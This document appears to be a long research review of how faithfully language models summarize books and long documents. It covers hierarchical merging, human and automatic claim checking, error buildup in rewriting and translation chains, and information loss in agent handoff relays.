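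Output length may explain some of the rest. For the one novel whose summaries Ou and Lapata print in full, the merged summary is more than twice as long as the single-pass summary. A longer summary has more chances to include the expert's facts, which helps recall in particular. Ou and Lapata checked this novel's summaries by hand against the book and found that the share of correct claims was almost the same, at 60.0 per cent for the single-pass summary and 59.1 per cent for the merged one. The merged summary contradicted the book more often, in 27.3 per cent of its claims compared with 20.0 per cent for the single-pass summary.

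The study by Wan and colleagues also has weaknesses. They say they did not tune their prompts rigorously, and they report the comparison only as a graph. They relied on MiniCheck, a small model that judges whether a text supports a sentence, and its agreement with human judgments was modest (63.3 per cent on a scale where guessing gives 50).

Together, the two papers give some reason not to split a text that fits comfortably in the context window. For texts near or beyond the limit, merging covered more of what experts considered important than a truncated single pass did. Neither paper gives good evidence that merging makes a summary's statements more accurate.

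All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer model may well read 150,000 tokens in one pass far better than Llama 3.1 did. More recent work has mostly approached the problem in other ways. *CourtPressGER* gives whole court decisions to models with large context windows and uses merging for the other models, so a difference in results could come from the model or from the method. *LongNovel* (2026) uses novel excerpts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, but it is a benchmark for detecting false statements in summaries. It is still unknown how much merging helps or hurts with a current model. Finding out would take a test in which the same model summarizes the same books both ways at the same output length.

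### Putting source passages back into the merge

Wu and colleagues had considered letting labelers, and perhaps the model, consult the original text when the summaries they were merging seemed confused. They thought that this might reduce the build-up of errors, but their models' windows were too short. Ou and Lapata tried a version of the idea with three ways of choosing passages from the source:

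- **Extraction:** a separate model, trained to pick out important sentences, selects up to 20 of them.
- **Retrieval:** a keyword search uses the summary of a chunk as its query and returns the passages, of about 100 tokens each, that match it best.
- **Citation:** the summarizing model labels each sentence it writes with the passage it came from, and software keeps the passages with the most labels.

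The chosen passages can either replace the summaries, so that the next level summarizes only source text, or support them, so that the model receives both. When the passages are used as support, the model is instructed to take the gist from the summaries and use the passages for proofreading. Combining the three ways of choosing passages with these two ways of using them gives six methods.

Each higher level selects its passages from those kept at the level below. The passages stay verbatim, but one dropped in the first selection can't return later. Retrieval also uses the summary as its query, so it tends to find evidence for what the summary already includes and is unlikely to find an event the summary left out.

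The paper's abstract claims that adding source passages consistently outperforms ordinary merging. Its own figures for the 70-billion-parameter model are less tidy:

| Method | Cases, precision | Cases, recall | Novels, precision | Novels, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merging | 57.5 | 41.5 | 59.4 | 32.7 |
| Extraction, support | 57.8 | 43.7 | 57.2 | 37.9 |
| Retrieval, support | 57.1 | 44.1 | 60.6 | 34.9 |
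| Citation, support | 54.6 | 41.0 | 52.7 | 33.3 |
| Extraction, replace | 50.6 | 36.9 | 45.1 | 15.9 |
| Retrieval, replace | 57.1 | 35.6 | 40.7 | 18.5 |
| Citation, replace | 46.7 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 22.1 |

Extraction with support, which Ou and Lapata consider the best method, raises precision by 0.3 points on the cases and lowers it by 2.2 on the novels. With the smaller model, it lowers precision on the novels by 5.5 points. Recall improves more reliably. Extraction and retrieval with support both raise it on both datasets and with both models, by 0.8 to 5.2 points. The paper's main reference-based score combines precision and recall, so it can rise through better recall alone, which seems to be mostly what happened.

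The hand check of one novel is more encouraging. In that check, 72.7 per cent of claims were correct for extraction with support, compared with 59.1 per cent for ordinary merging. But these percentages would be consistent with summaries of only 22 claims each, and the difference would then be three claims.

Replacing the summaries worked badly, especially on novels, where recall fell by a third to a half. The resulting summaries dwelt on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. A passage from a novel also takes more words to convey an event than a summary does, so fewer events fit into each merge. Raising the limit on a merge from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens helped the smaller model somewhat, but its combined score on novels was still 27.9, compared with 37.8 for ordinary merging at 8,000.

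AlignScore gives the opposite ranking. For the larger model on novels, citation with replacement scored 78.4 and ordinary merging scored 57.8. A summary made from a handful of quoted passages can stay close to the source and still miss most of the plot, so a high AlignScore doesn't rule out very large omissions.

### Where in the text the losses fall

A passage's position in the source affects how well a summary preserves it. Wu and colleagues' labelers noticed that the model concentrated on earlier material. In the single-pass part of their study, Wan and colleagues matched each summary sentence to the input document that best supported it and compared the support scores by document position. On four of six datasets, most models showed a U-shaped pattern, with sentences matched to the first and last documents better supported than those matched to the middle ones.

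The pattern had exceptions. Mixtral, an open model, tended to favour the beginning. On inputs of 100 documents (about 88,000 words), Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the middle than on either end.

To test whether position was the cause, they moved the most important documents around and had GPT-4o summarize each arrangement. Putting them in the middle gave the lowest faithfulness on the sets of news articles and on one collection of scientific texts, but the highest on two others. In those two, the documents were sections of a single scientific paper, so moving them also disrupted the paper's argument. With 100 documents, GPT-4o scored 62.7 when the important ones came first and 84.6 when they came last.

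Length may account for some of this. When Wan and colleagues added the sections of a scientific paper one at a time, faithfulness fell at first and then recovered as the model began to focus on the latest sections. The risk to a fact halfway through a text might therefore depend on the text's length.

In the experiments, neither merging nor updating brought the middle documents up to the level of the rest, even though every chunk gets its own call. A merge also has a beginning, middle and end. Updating created a new pattern in which, on three datasets, some middle documents had no matching sentence in the summary, because GPT-4o tended either to keep its summary of the first document or to switch to the last one. Under r^d, the chance of survival rises smoothly from the first chunk to the last, but here the first document sometimes survived when the ones after it did not.

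Telling the model which part of the text to focus on helped a little. Asking it to focus on the beginning or the end usually improved faithfulness there, but GPT-4o often failed to follow a request to focus on the middle. On one set of medical papers, asking the model to focus on the beginning improved faithfulness for the middle sections more than any other prompt did.

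## Checking book summaries claim by claim

The most direct way to test a book summary is to go through its claims with someone who has read the book. Suitable readers are hard to find because a novel takes many hours to read and well-known novels, which models may have memorized, make a poor test. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used the freelance site Upwork to hire 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure, then bought 26 books that these readers listed. The books average 121,000 tokens, and nearly all are novels from 2023 or 2024.

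### Twenty-six books and their readers

Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging, using Chang and colleagues' prompts. GPT-4 then split each summary into claims that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns. A reader checked all five summaries of a book in random order, with a searchable copy of the text, and labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. Readers also gave reasons and, where they could, quotations. They spent about 11 hours on each book and earned $200 for it. The readers judged 3,158 claims in total.

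| Model | Largest chunk (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 7% | 2% | under 1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 13% | 11% | 4% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 17% | 11% | 3% |

(In their text, Kim and colleagues give 90 per cent for Claude and 70 for Mixtral.)

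Readers marked every claim as faithful in only four of the 130 summaries, none of them by Claude 3 Opus. In the worst summary, two-thirds of the claims were wrong or only partly right. The labels seem fairly reliable. For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second reader, who agreed with the first on 91 per cent of 115 claims.

The ranking reflects both model quality and chunk size. At 2,048 tokens a chunk, an average book makes 60 chunks. After the model summarizes each chunk, merging the summaries in pairs takes six more levels, so it rewrites each detail seven times. Claude's limit was longer than every book but one, and it often read the whole book at once, which may explain part of its lead. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had the same share of faithful claims, although one read chunks nearly fifty times as long as the other. They are different models, so the comparison doesn't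 isolate the effect of chunk size, but it gives no sign that repeated rewriting made the claims less accurate.

### What it takes to refute a false claim

Kim and colleagues sorted 205 of the unfaithful claims by subject. The largest group (38.6 per cent) misdescribed a state, such as a character's traits or a relationship, and 31.5 per cent misreported an event. Claims about causes and motives made up 11.2 per cent, as did claims about the narrative as a whole, such as its themes or structure. The remaining 7.5 per cent were about what characters think or feel.

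Two claims about *The Guest*, a thriller whose main character is called Alex, show how much the work of refuting a claim can vary. A single passage refutes the claim that Alex attends a gathering at Victor's house, because the gathering is at Helen's. Refuting "Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences" takes more reading. The reader argues that Jack comes from a wealthy, privileged home, while the book gives just enough of Alex's background to show that her life isn't sheltered like his, so they have no shared experiences to bond over. Only someone who has read the whole novel can know that it doesn't give them a shared experience elsewhere.

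Kim and colleagues found that 50.2 per cent of the unfaithful claims required this sort of indirect reasoning to check, while 36.8 per cent required only one step. Checking the rest depended on a subjective judgment or on information from outside the book. For example, one summary described *Wildfire* as the first book in its series when it is the second.

Readers found it difficult to quote evidence even when they were sure of their answer. One wrote "I could recite the entire book" in response to a very general claim about what kind of book it was.

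### What the readers found missing

The readers also commented on each summary as a whole, and complained of missing content in 52 per cent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries, 65 per cent of GPT-4's and Mixtral's, 81 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's and 85 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Key events were the most common omission, missing from between a third and two-thirds of the summaries, depending on the model. These figures are minimums, because nobody asked the readers to list every omission.

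A summary can include two facts but omit the link between them. In *Divine Rivals*, the heroine, Iris, exchanges letters with a stranger called Carver, who is really her rival Roman. GPT-4 Turbo's summary mentions both Carver and Roman but never explains that they are the same person.

The summaries averaged about 450 words, so they had to leave out nearly everything in the books. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries also gave too much weight to the end of the book and too little to the beginning.

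Kim and colleagues left the front and back matter in the texts, and this material affected 19 to 35 per cent of each model's summaries, except Claude's. Some summaries included thanks to the author's agent. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of a fantasy novel about a woman named Lilith added a second plot about an Instagram influencer, a TikTok creator and a political activist on Twitter. The novel has none of these characters and isn't set in the modern world. The model apparently built the plot from a mention of the author's social media accounts.

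Claude 3 Opus reacted differently to the same material. For two books, *The Guest* and *Same Time Next Year*, it refused to merge the summaries because they did not seem to belong to the same story. In the case of *The Guest*, one summary described Alex's time in the Hamptons, and the other reported that its excerpt was a table of contents or metadata. So the parts did disagree, but not about the plot. (Both books are well under Claude's chunk limit, and it is unclear why they had a second chunk at all.)

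GPT-4 split the refusals into claims as it did the other summaries, and a reader found most of those from *The Guest* incomprehensible. Claude's percentages leave out both books, which would lower its share of faithful claims from 91 to 89 per cent. Kim and colleagues consider a refusal better than an invented story. In a pipeline, a refusal also lets people see that something went wrong.

### How an automatic check works

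Human judgments cost about $40 per summary in FABLES, too much for routine use. Automatic checks usually take three steps. First, a model splits the summary into claims. Then software or a model finds the source passages relevant to each claim. Finally, a model judges whether those passages entail the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passages are. The share of claims that pass is the summary's precision.

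*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) adds safeguards to the second step. Software assigns a number to every sentence, and the model returns the numbers of the sentences it selects as relevant, along with a summary of them. The software discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model cannot invent a quotation. For a summary tree, the check starts with the texts that went into the final summary and works down towards the source. If a claim has support at one level but not at the level below, the error probably entered between them.

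Splitting a summary into separate claims can hide a distortion. In the invented drug trial, the second-level summary gave the result for 61 patients as the result for all 240. Suppose a model splits that sentence into "the trial had 240 adults" and "headache days fell by 4.0 a month with the drug". The report supports both claims, so checking each one separately misses the error, which was in joining them. Kim and colleagues reduce this risk by telling GPT-4 to keep the time, place and cause with each claim. Metropolitansky and Larson split claims further, but judge only the whole claim and use the pieces as context.

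SummaC and AlignScore, the two source-based measures that Ou and Lapata used, rely on smaller trained models and compare pieces of text directly. In its simplest form, SummaC pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence and estimates how likely the first is to entail the second. With e for that estimate, dᵢ for a source sentence and sⱼ for one of n summary sentences,

score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ e(dᵢ, sⱼ)

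Each summary sentence gets the score of its best match, and these scores are averaged over the summary. AlignScore does much the same with source passages of about 350 tokens, using a model trained on a wider range of tasks. Because only the best match counts, a single passage has to support the whole sentence, so a true statement that combines chapters 3 and 30 may score badly. A false statement may also score well if it resembles one passage. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) note in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that entailment-based checks catch swapped names and flipped negations, but that changed quantities, reversed causes and reordered events are still hard to detect reliably.

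Judges also differ in how strict they are. The prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells the model to reject unsupported inferences and to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. Other prompts explicitly allow reasonable inferences, so the same summary could get quite different scores.

Whether claims are checked against the book or against a reference summary makes a bigger difference. Checking against a reference summary, as Ou and Lapata's fact precision does, penalizes true statements that the expert who wrote the summary left out, and gives a model credit for repeating the expert's mistakes. However, the reference also provides a list of what someone considered important, which is necessary for measuring recall. The book alone doesn't provide such a list, so checking claims against it measures only precision.

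### How many false claims automatic raters caught

Kim and colleagues tested automatic raters on seven of the shorter books. They kept the 654 claims that readers had called faithful and the 69 they had called unfaithful, and dropped the partly supported ones as too subjective. A model labelled each claim true or false, given different amounts of evidence. The scores below are F1 for the unfaithful claims. F1 combines the share of false claims caught with the share of flagged claims that were false, and is high only when both are high.

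| Evidence the rater received | Rater | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.7 |
| Five passages from a keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.9 |
| Quotations chosen by the human readers | GPT-4 Turbo | 25.9 |
| The whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.6 |
| The whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 58.2 |

The readers' quotations were of limited help. They were often short and full of pronouns, so a rater without the rest of the book could not tell who they were about.

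Given the whole book, Claude 3 Opus caught 41 of the 69 false claims. Three-quarters of the 28 it missed needed indirect reasoning to refute. It also flagged 31 faithful claims as false, so more than two in five of its warnings were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 92 per cent, only slightly better than the 90 per cent it would have scored by calling every claim faithful.

Using Claude as the rater also saved little money. Running it on whole books cost about $1,070, or roughly $1.50 per claim, compared with about $1.65 per claim for the human readers. Prices have since changed and models have improved, so a current model may well be cheaper and more accurate. But any report of a model rater's accuracy should also include how many false claims the rater missed.

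### Why one framework found 95 per cent extrinsic errors

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, evaluate summaries of novels without asking a rater to read the whole book. They cut 16 recent novels into 407 chunks of about 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o extracted a tree of key facts from each chunk, with the main idea at the root, supporting events or ideas as branches, and details as leaves. It also wrote two questions per chunk, one about the plot and one about the meaning. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, then read each whole novel and answered every question with a summary. GPT-4o checked which of the chunk's key facts each summary contained.

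This measures omission against a list fixed in advance, which FABLES did not have. On questions about the plot, the summaries contained between 77 and 95 per cent of the main ideas, depending on the model and the position in the book, but only 43 to 64 per cent of the branches and 15 to 38 per cent of the details. A summary has to leave out some details, but longer answers did not have higher recall, so lack of space does not seem to be the whole explanation.

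Deng and colleagues found that average recall of plot details was 24 per cent for the first fifth of the book, 22 to 23 per cent for the next three fifths and 31 per cent for the last. They describe the losses as worst in the middle, but the main difference seems to be the higher recall at the end. The readers in FABLES had also noticed too much emphasis on endings.

Using the framework to check faithfulness, GPT-4o judged only 58 per cent of the summary sentences to be faithful for questions about meaning, and 55 per cent for questions about the plot. It classed 95 per cent of the errors as extrinsic. Deng and colleagues infer that models have a basic tendency to make up plausible content and seldom misreport the source.

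GPT-4o judged each sentence against only the chunk that the question came from, while the model that wrote the summary had read the whole novel, about 25 chunks on average. The prompt offers only one kind of extrinsic error, the "out-of-article error", which it defines as information that isn't in the text or reasonably inferable from it. Here the text is just the chunk, so a true detail from six chapters earlier can count as an extrinsic error.

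Deng and colleagues checked the judge against three experts, who agreed with it on 91.6 per cent of a sample. The experts decided whether "the source document" supported each sentence, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that meant the chunk or the novel. If it meant the chunk, the agreement shows only that GPT-4o applied the same rule as the experts. Another automatic evaluator, which received the full text, agreed with the experts just 52.9 per cent of the time. That could be because checking against a whole novel is hard, as in FABLES, or because the evaluator rightly accepted sentences with support elsewhere in the book.

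Two other choices probably raised the count. The judge assessed whole sentences, so one unsupported clause could fail a sentence that was otherwise correct. The questions about meaning also invite interpretation. One was how a series of events involving a character called Holmes illustrates "vulnerability, trust, and commitment", which is hard to answer using only what the excerpt states.

The scores give some reason to think that stray material from other chapters isn't the only problem. Sentences that matched none of the chunk's key facts were the least likely to pass, but including them barely changes the average, so there can't have been many. Most of the failed sentences must therefore have contained something from the right passage and added to it. The judge had no way to check whether the additions were true of the novel.

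The readers in FABLES did know the whole book, and they mostly found contradictions instead. Only 19.4 per cent of their objections to unfaithful claims cited a lack of support, while 50.5 per cent cited a direct contradiction with the book and 30.1 per cent an indirect one. The models and tasks were different, and FABLES left partly supported claims out of this analysis, so the true share of extrinsic errors in Deng and colleagues' summaries could well be above 19 per cent. But most of the gap between 19 and 95 per cent probably comes from the method. Readers of the 16 novels could settle the matter by checking a sample of the sentences classed as out-of-article.

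### What is known about newer models

Kim and colleagues generated their summaries in February 2024, and the six models in Deng and colleagues' main comparison also date from 2024. No study seems to have asked people who had read the books to check each claim in summaries by models from 2025 or 2026. Metropolitansky and Larson generated new summaries of 22 books for a FABLES-based dataset of 734 labelled claims. But they built the dataset to test their checker, and nearly half its labels come from matching claims to information that the original readers had already accepted.

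The closest evidence on recent models is from Liu and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others on five kinds of source, including long Chinese literary texts. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. Across the five datasets, human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher than the humans for coherence. This suggests that recent models still write coherent summaries more reliably than informative and faithful ones, though the ratings don't measure how many claims in a summary are false.

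Liu and colleagues also split the summaries into claims, but used software to check the claims against web search results. This measures factuality rather than faithfulness, and they acknowledge that search engines may cover Chinese fiction poorly.

Other work tests whether models can check claims about whole novels. For *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), Karpinska, Thai and colleagues had readers of 67 recent novels write 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. A model gets credit only for labelling both correctly, so guessing would score about 25%. *CLIPPER* (2025) uses the same rule with 479 older books, and *SagaScale* (2026) tests models with questions about full novels. A model that does well on these tests might be a better rater than Claude 3 Opus was. Its own summaries could still omit important events, because the tests supply the claims and questions,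 so the model never has to decide what matters.

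## Summaries written from earlier summaries

A summary of a summary is usually both shorter than the first summary and further from the source. Measuring the harm done by the extra rewriting alone requires comparing texts of the same length that have been rewritten different numbers of times. The comparisons of book-summarizing methods don't allow this because they also change the chunk size, the model or the final length. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019) made this comparison with people doing the rewriting.

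### Medical abstracts halved five times

The study used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters. One crowd worker shortened an abstract to about 1,000 characters, another shortened the result to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and 64. Control workers wrote summaries of the same lengths straight from the abstract. Each abstract had eight chains and eight control summaries at every length. A 64-character summary has to leave out nearly everything either way, so any difference between the two groups comes from the intermediate summaries.

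The team listed the facts in each abstract under four headings: participants, intervention, outcomes and conclusion. Raters then judged whether each summary stated a fact in full, gave only its essence, left it out or contradicted it.

The chains stated fewer facts in full than the controls did, and the gap was widest for outcomes and conclusions. For conclusions, the gap was more than 15 percentage points according to the paper's results section and about 25 according to its introduction. The chains also tended to keep side details and lose the point of the study. In the 64-character controls, 14 per cent of the fully stated facts were about the participants and 13 per cent were conclusions. At the end of the chains, the figures were 29 per cent and 4 per cent.

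One of the abstracts reports that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but less likely once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. In one chain, the summaries conveyed this less and less well as they got shorter, and the last one contradicted the study. A conclusion like this becomes wrong if a summary leaves out its qualification, whereas a sample size is still correct on its own. Control workers could also reread the conclusion in the abstract, while a worker late in a chain had to guess the point of the study from what the earlier summaries had kept.

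Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how likely key phrases and facts were to survive one more step. The chance rose along the chain for key phrases such as "mortality", as one would expect if the phrases most at risk disappear early, but it fell for facts. The formula r^d, which assumes the same chance r at each of d steps, fits neither. The difference also means that software checking a summary for the source's important terms can miss a loss of facts, because the words may survive without the relation between them.

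Intermediate summaries sometimes helped. Summaries written from the best summary of the previous step kept most kinds of fact at least as well as the controls did, but kept the conclusion less well. A clear 500-character text is probably easier to shorten than an abstract full of jargon. But the team picked the best summaries using the raters' judgments, which wouldn't be available in a real chain.

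Workers also took a quiz on the topic. Among the controls, those with high scores lost significantly fewer facts than those with low scores, but in the chains the score made no significant difference to the number lost. Knowing the subject seems to help people interpret a source, but they can't use that knowledge to work out what an earlier summary left out.

### A hundred rounds of translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested repetition without shortening. They had language models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back a hundred times, with a prompt to preserve all of the meaning.

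One news story was about a lorry driver fined because slabs fell off his vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story was about a bus fined $50,000 because a large rock fell from it. After 50, the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion. After 100, a small car was getting the compensation. The explosion is a fabrication, but most of the other changes are distortions. The number 50,000 appears in every version that the paper prints, first as the value of a car, then as a fine, and then as compensation.

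Chains through French, German or Dutch lost much less than chains through Thai. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. They measured factuality as the share of a text's statements that the original supports, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. When every round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English, factuality was 5.4 per cent after 10 rounds and 4 per cent after 100. Almost all the loss therefore happened in the first 10 rounds, or 50 translations. If every round had lost the same share, nothing measurable would have remained by round 100. The remaining few per cent may be statements so general that almost any version of the story supports them.

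Temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, also mattered. At a temperature near zero, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, factuality in the French chains dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. This makes sense because a model that gets back a text it has already produced tends to produce the same translation again. At a temperature of 1, factuality kept falling. A stricter prompt also reduced the loss. The temperature and prompt tests used only 30 articles and one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and none of the models in the paper had more than about 9 billion.

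*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) uses the term attractor for a state that a chain of texts tends to drift towards. In its experiments, models rephrased, continued or took inspiration from the previous text, and the researchers tracked each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. The distributions of these properties after many steps often differed significantly from those after one step. The attractors were stronger when the task left the model more freedom. The paper warns that a bias too small to notice in one output can grow over a chain. These properties are mostly stylistic, so the results don't show how quickly facts disappear. But they are a reason not to judge a chain by testing one step, especially if the prompt leaves the model free to decide what to write.

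### Twelve facts in six messages

Agents usually hand over facts in the same language, and they may use much stronger models than the translation chains did. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Sicheng Zeng tested this case with a relay of models. Software generated short briefs about a software migration, an incident or a shipment, each containing 12 invented facts, such as who owned a ticket, how many days remained and what nobody was allowed to roll back. Each model read only the previous message and had to write out the complete handoff again. A strong model then answered 12 questions from each message alone, and software compared the answers with the original facts.

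Zeng tried five message formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly
- JSON, a data format with labelled fields, using the same six fields every time
- triples, with a subject, a relation and an object on each line
- key-value lines, where the model chooses its own labels

When DeepSeek-v4-flash wrote all the messages, fact recall after six hops was at least 0.973 in every format. Prose with the instruction reached 1.000 and used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON. In another test, each model first had to identify the most urgent part of the handoff. The messages became 24 to 53 per cent longer, but recall changed by less than two percentage points.

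Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, lost much more:

| Format | Recall, first message | Recall, sixth message | Percentage points lost in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with instruction | 0.962 | 0.817 | 14.5 |
| JSON | 0.800 | 0.753 | 4.7 |
| Triples | 0.819 | 0.612 | 20.7 |
| Key-value lines | 0.765 | 0.623 | 14.2 |

Free prose lost the most after the first message, at 21.8 points.

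The total loss has two parts. Encoding loss occurs when the model turns the brief into the required format, and drift occurs afterwards, as each model copies a message already in that format. JSON had a large encoding loss but little drift, and it moved from fourth place after the first message to second after the sixth.

A single r can't describe this. If r were 0.800, the share of facts in the first JSON message, r^d would predict a recall of 0.26 after six messages, far below the actual 0.753. Separating the two losses gives

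recall after d messages ≈ e × r^(d−1)

where e is the share that survives encoding and r is the share that survives each later copy. For JSON, e is 0.800 and r works out at about 0.988. For prose with the instruction, e is 0.962 and r is about 0.968. These two values are so close that the simple formula does well, predicting 0.79 where the test found 0.817. The simple formula can therefore be a fair guide when every step does the same kind of work, but not when the first step is much harder than the rest.

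If both trends continued, JSON would overtake prose with the instruction at about the ninth or tenth message, but nobody tested chains that long. It is unclear why JSON drifts so little. Key-value lines had a similar encoding loss and then drifted three times as much, so structure alone isn't enough to keep drift low. A fixed set of fields may help by giving every fact a place that the next model has to fill. Another possible reason is that the model saw a lot of JSON in training.

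In three of the formats, the small model's messages contained the right names and numbers more often than they led to right answers, by 3 to 5 percentage points. This suggests the model sometimes kept a name but gave that person the wrong role. Similarly, key phrases lasted better than facts in the human chains.

### A wrong name planted halfway

Zeng also tested what happens to an error after it enters a chain. In relays with the small model, software changed the owner's name in the third message, for example from Felix Okafor to Hassan Petrov. The relay then continued twice, once from the altered message and once from the unaltered one. The test could be run on only 164 of 200 chains, because the true name had already disappeared from the others.

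The wrong name was still in the sixth message in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. The true name survived in 86 to 100 per cent of the unaltered chains. The model copied a false name about as reliably as a true one, so a format that resists change also preserves errors, and agreement among the fourth, fifth and sixth messages is not evidence that the name is right.

No model could have corrected this error, because nothing else in the brief identified the owner. The test doesn't cover mistakes that conflict with another fact, such as a total that doesn't match its parts.

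The wrong name had no detectable effect on the other 11 facts, although the estimate for free prose was too imprecise to rule out a loss of up to 13 percentage points. An owner's name also has few connections to the rest of a brief. A wrong start date could do more damage if later agents used it to work out deadlines.

### Notes about games with hidden rules

In Zeng's relays, the original brief contained everything worth passing on. On a long task, agents also have to pass on things they are still working out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu used 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure what happens to this kind of knowledge.

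One game has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by being off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. The attempt ends if the agent takes more than three moves. Nothing on the screen explains these rules or the goal. Scores range from 0 to 5, with 5 for reaching the goal.

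Each attempt at a game, called a life, has the same rules as the last but a different starting position, so copying a successful series of moves doesn't help. The rules of every game fit into 300 characters. When given the designer's note, all six models averaged at least 4.61, and without it none averaged more than 2.21.

In the main comparison, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the relay, eight agents played one life each. Each received a note of at most 300 characters from the agent before it, and wrote a new one after playing. The share of learning that failed to pass through the notes is

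(M − R) / (M − S)

where M is the single agent's average score in lives five to eight, R is the relay's average over the same lives, and S is the score of an agent that knows nothing. For the model gpt-6.1-sol, this is (4.41 − 3.77) / (4.41 − 1.96), or 26 per cent. The lowest loss was 19 per cent, for gpt-6-astra, and the highest was 48 per cent, for gpt-5.6-luna. By its eighth life, the relay had reached the level of a single agent after about four lives for four of the models, and after two and a half or three for the other two.

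### Separating three causes of loss

The relay differs from the single agent in three ways. A new agent plays each life, it has only 300 characters about the past, and the writer of those characters has seen only the previous note and one life. Liu added two conditions to separate these. In one, each new agent receives the complete record of screens and actions from earlier lives, with no note. In the other, each agent plays from a 300-character note, but whoever writes the next note can read the complete record. The scores for gpt-6.1-sol on the ten games where it lost the most were:

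| What the player has | What the writer of the note has | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own full history | No note | M = 4.24 |
| Complete record of earlier lives | No note | F = 4.29 |
| 300-character note | Complete record | C = 3.47 |
| 300-character note | Previous note and one life | R = 1.65 |

Each row differs from the next in one respect, so the loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

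2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent had no detectable effect, since the small negative value is well within the range of chance. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 points. Compressing it repeatedly lowered the score by another 1.82 points, or 70 per cent of the total loss. Both kinds of note had the same length limit, so lack of space can't explain this additional loss.

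Repeated compression accounted for 82 per cent of the loss for gpt-6-astra and 40 per cent for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra. For gpt-5.6-terra, compressing once caused about as much loss as repeated compression, because this model also wrote poorer notes from the complete record.

The figure of 82 per cent needs some care because new agents with the complete record scored 0.49 points higher than the single gpt-6-astra agent, which offsets part of the loss from compression. Repetition accounted for about 60 per cent of the loss from compression alone. Liu also chose the ten games for each model because its relay had done badly in them compared with the single agent. Some of those results were probably bad luck, which would make writing from the record look more effective than it is.

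Tests on more games partly address this concern. Letting the writer read the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that gpt-6.1-sol lost across all 56 games (61 per cent), and 0.45 of the 0.54 points that gpt-6-astra lost across 29 games. Repeated compression still seems to be the largest cause of the loss for the two strongest models.

Changing the instructions made little difference. With a 300-character limit, gpt-6.1-sol's relay scored 1.65 with the ordinary prompt, 1.98 when the prompt asked for a revision of the old note, and 1.57 when it asked for a list of confirmed, rejected and open ideas. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased the score to 3.83. The longer notes had room for observations that the writer couldn't yet explain.

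### Copying a fact and discovering one

Zeng's strong model lost at most 2.7 per cent of the facts in six messages, while even the best model in Liu's relays failed to pass on a fifth of what it could learn. The contents of Liu's notes largely explain the difference between the two relay experiments. Another model compared each note with a list of the game's rules. When a note by gpt-6.1-sol had a rule right, the next note also had it right in 89 per cent of cases, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it in only 14 per cent.

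The notes therefore kept most of what they already contained but seldom gained anything new. On average, they had 30 per cent of the rules right after the first life and 50 per cent after the fifth, and then stopped improving. A chain that loses 11 per cent of its correct rules at each step, as these notes did, and gains 14 per cent of those it lacks would level off at about 56 per cent, close to the level the notes reached. Wrong rules were less common but tended to stay, with 60 per cent repeated in the next note and 16 per cent corrected.

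Suppose that in the game with the dials, one agent sees a dim lamp when a dial setting of 2 works, and the next sees a blinking lamp when the same setting fails. An agent that can read the complete record could compare the two observations and guess that the lamp shows the right setting. But the first agent has no reason to mention the lamp in a short note, so if the second agent sees only that note, it has nothing to compare with its own observation.

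This explanation fits the results for different games. In games where the single gpt-6.1-sol agent reached the goal within two lives, the relay lost only 0.03 points. The relay lost 0.62 where the agent needed three or four lives, and 1.01 where it needed more or never succeeded. When one life is enough to discover the rules, the note only has to state them, much as in Zeng's relays.

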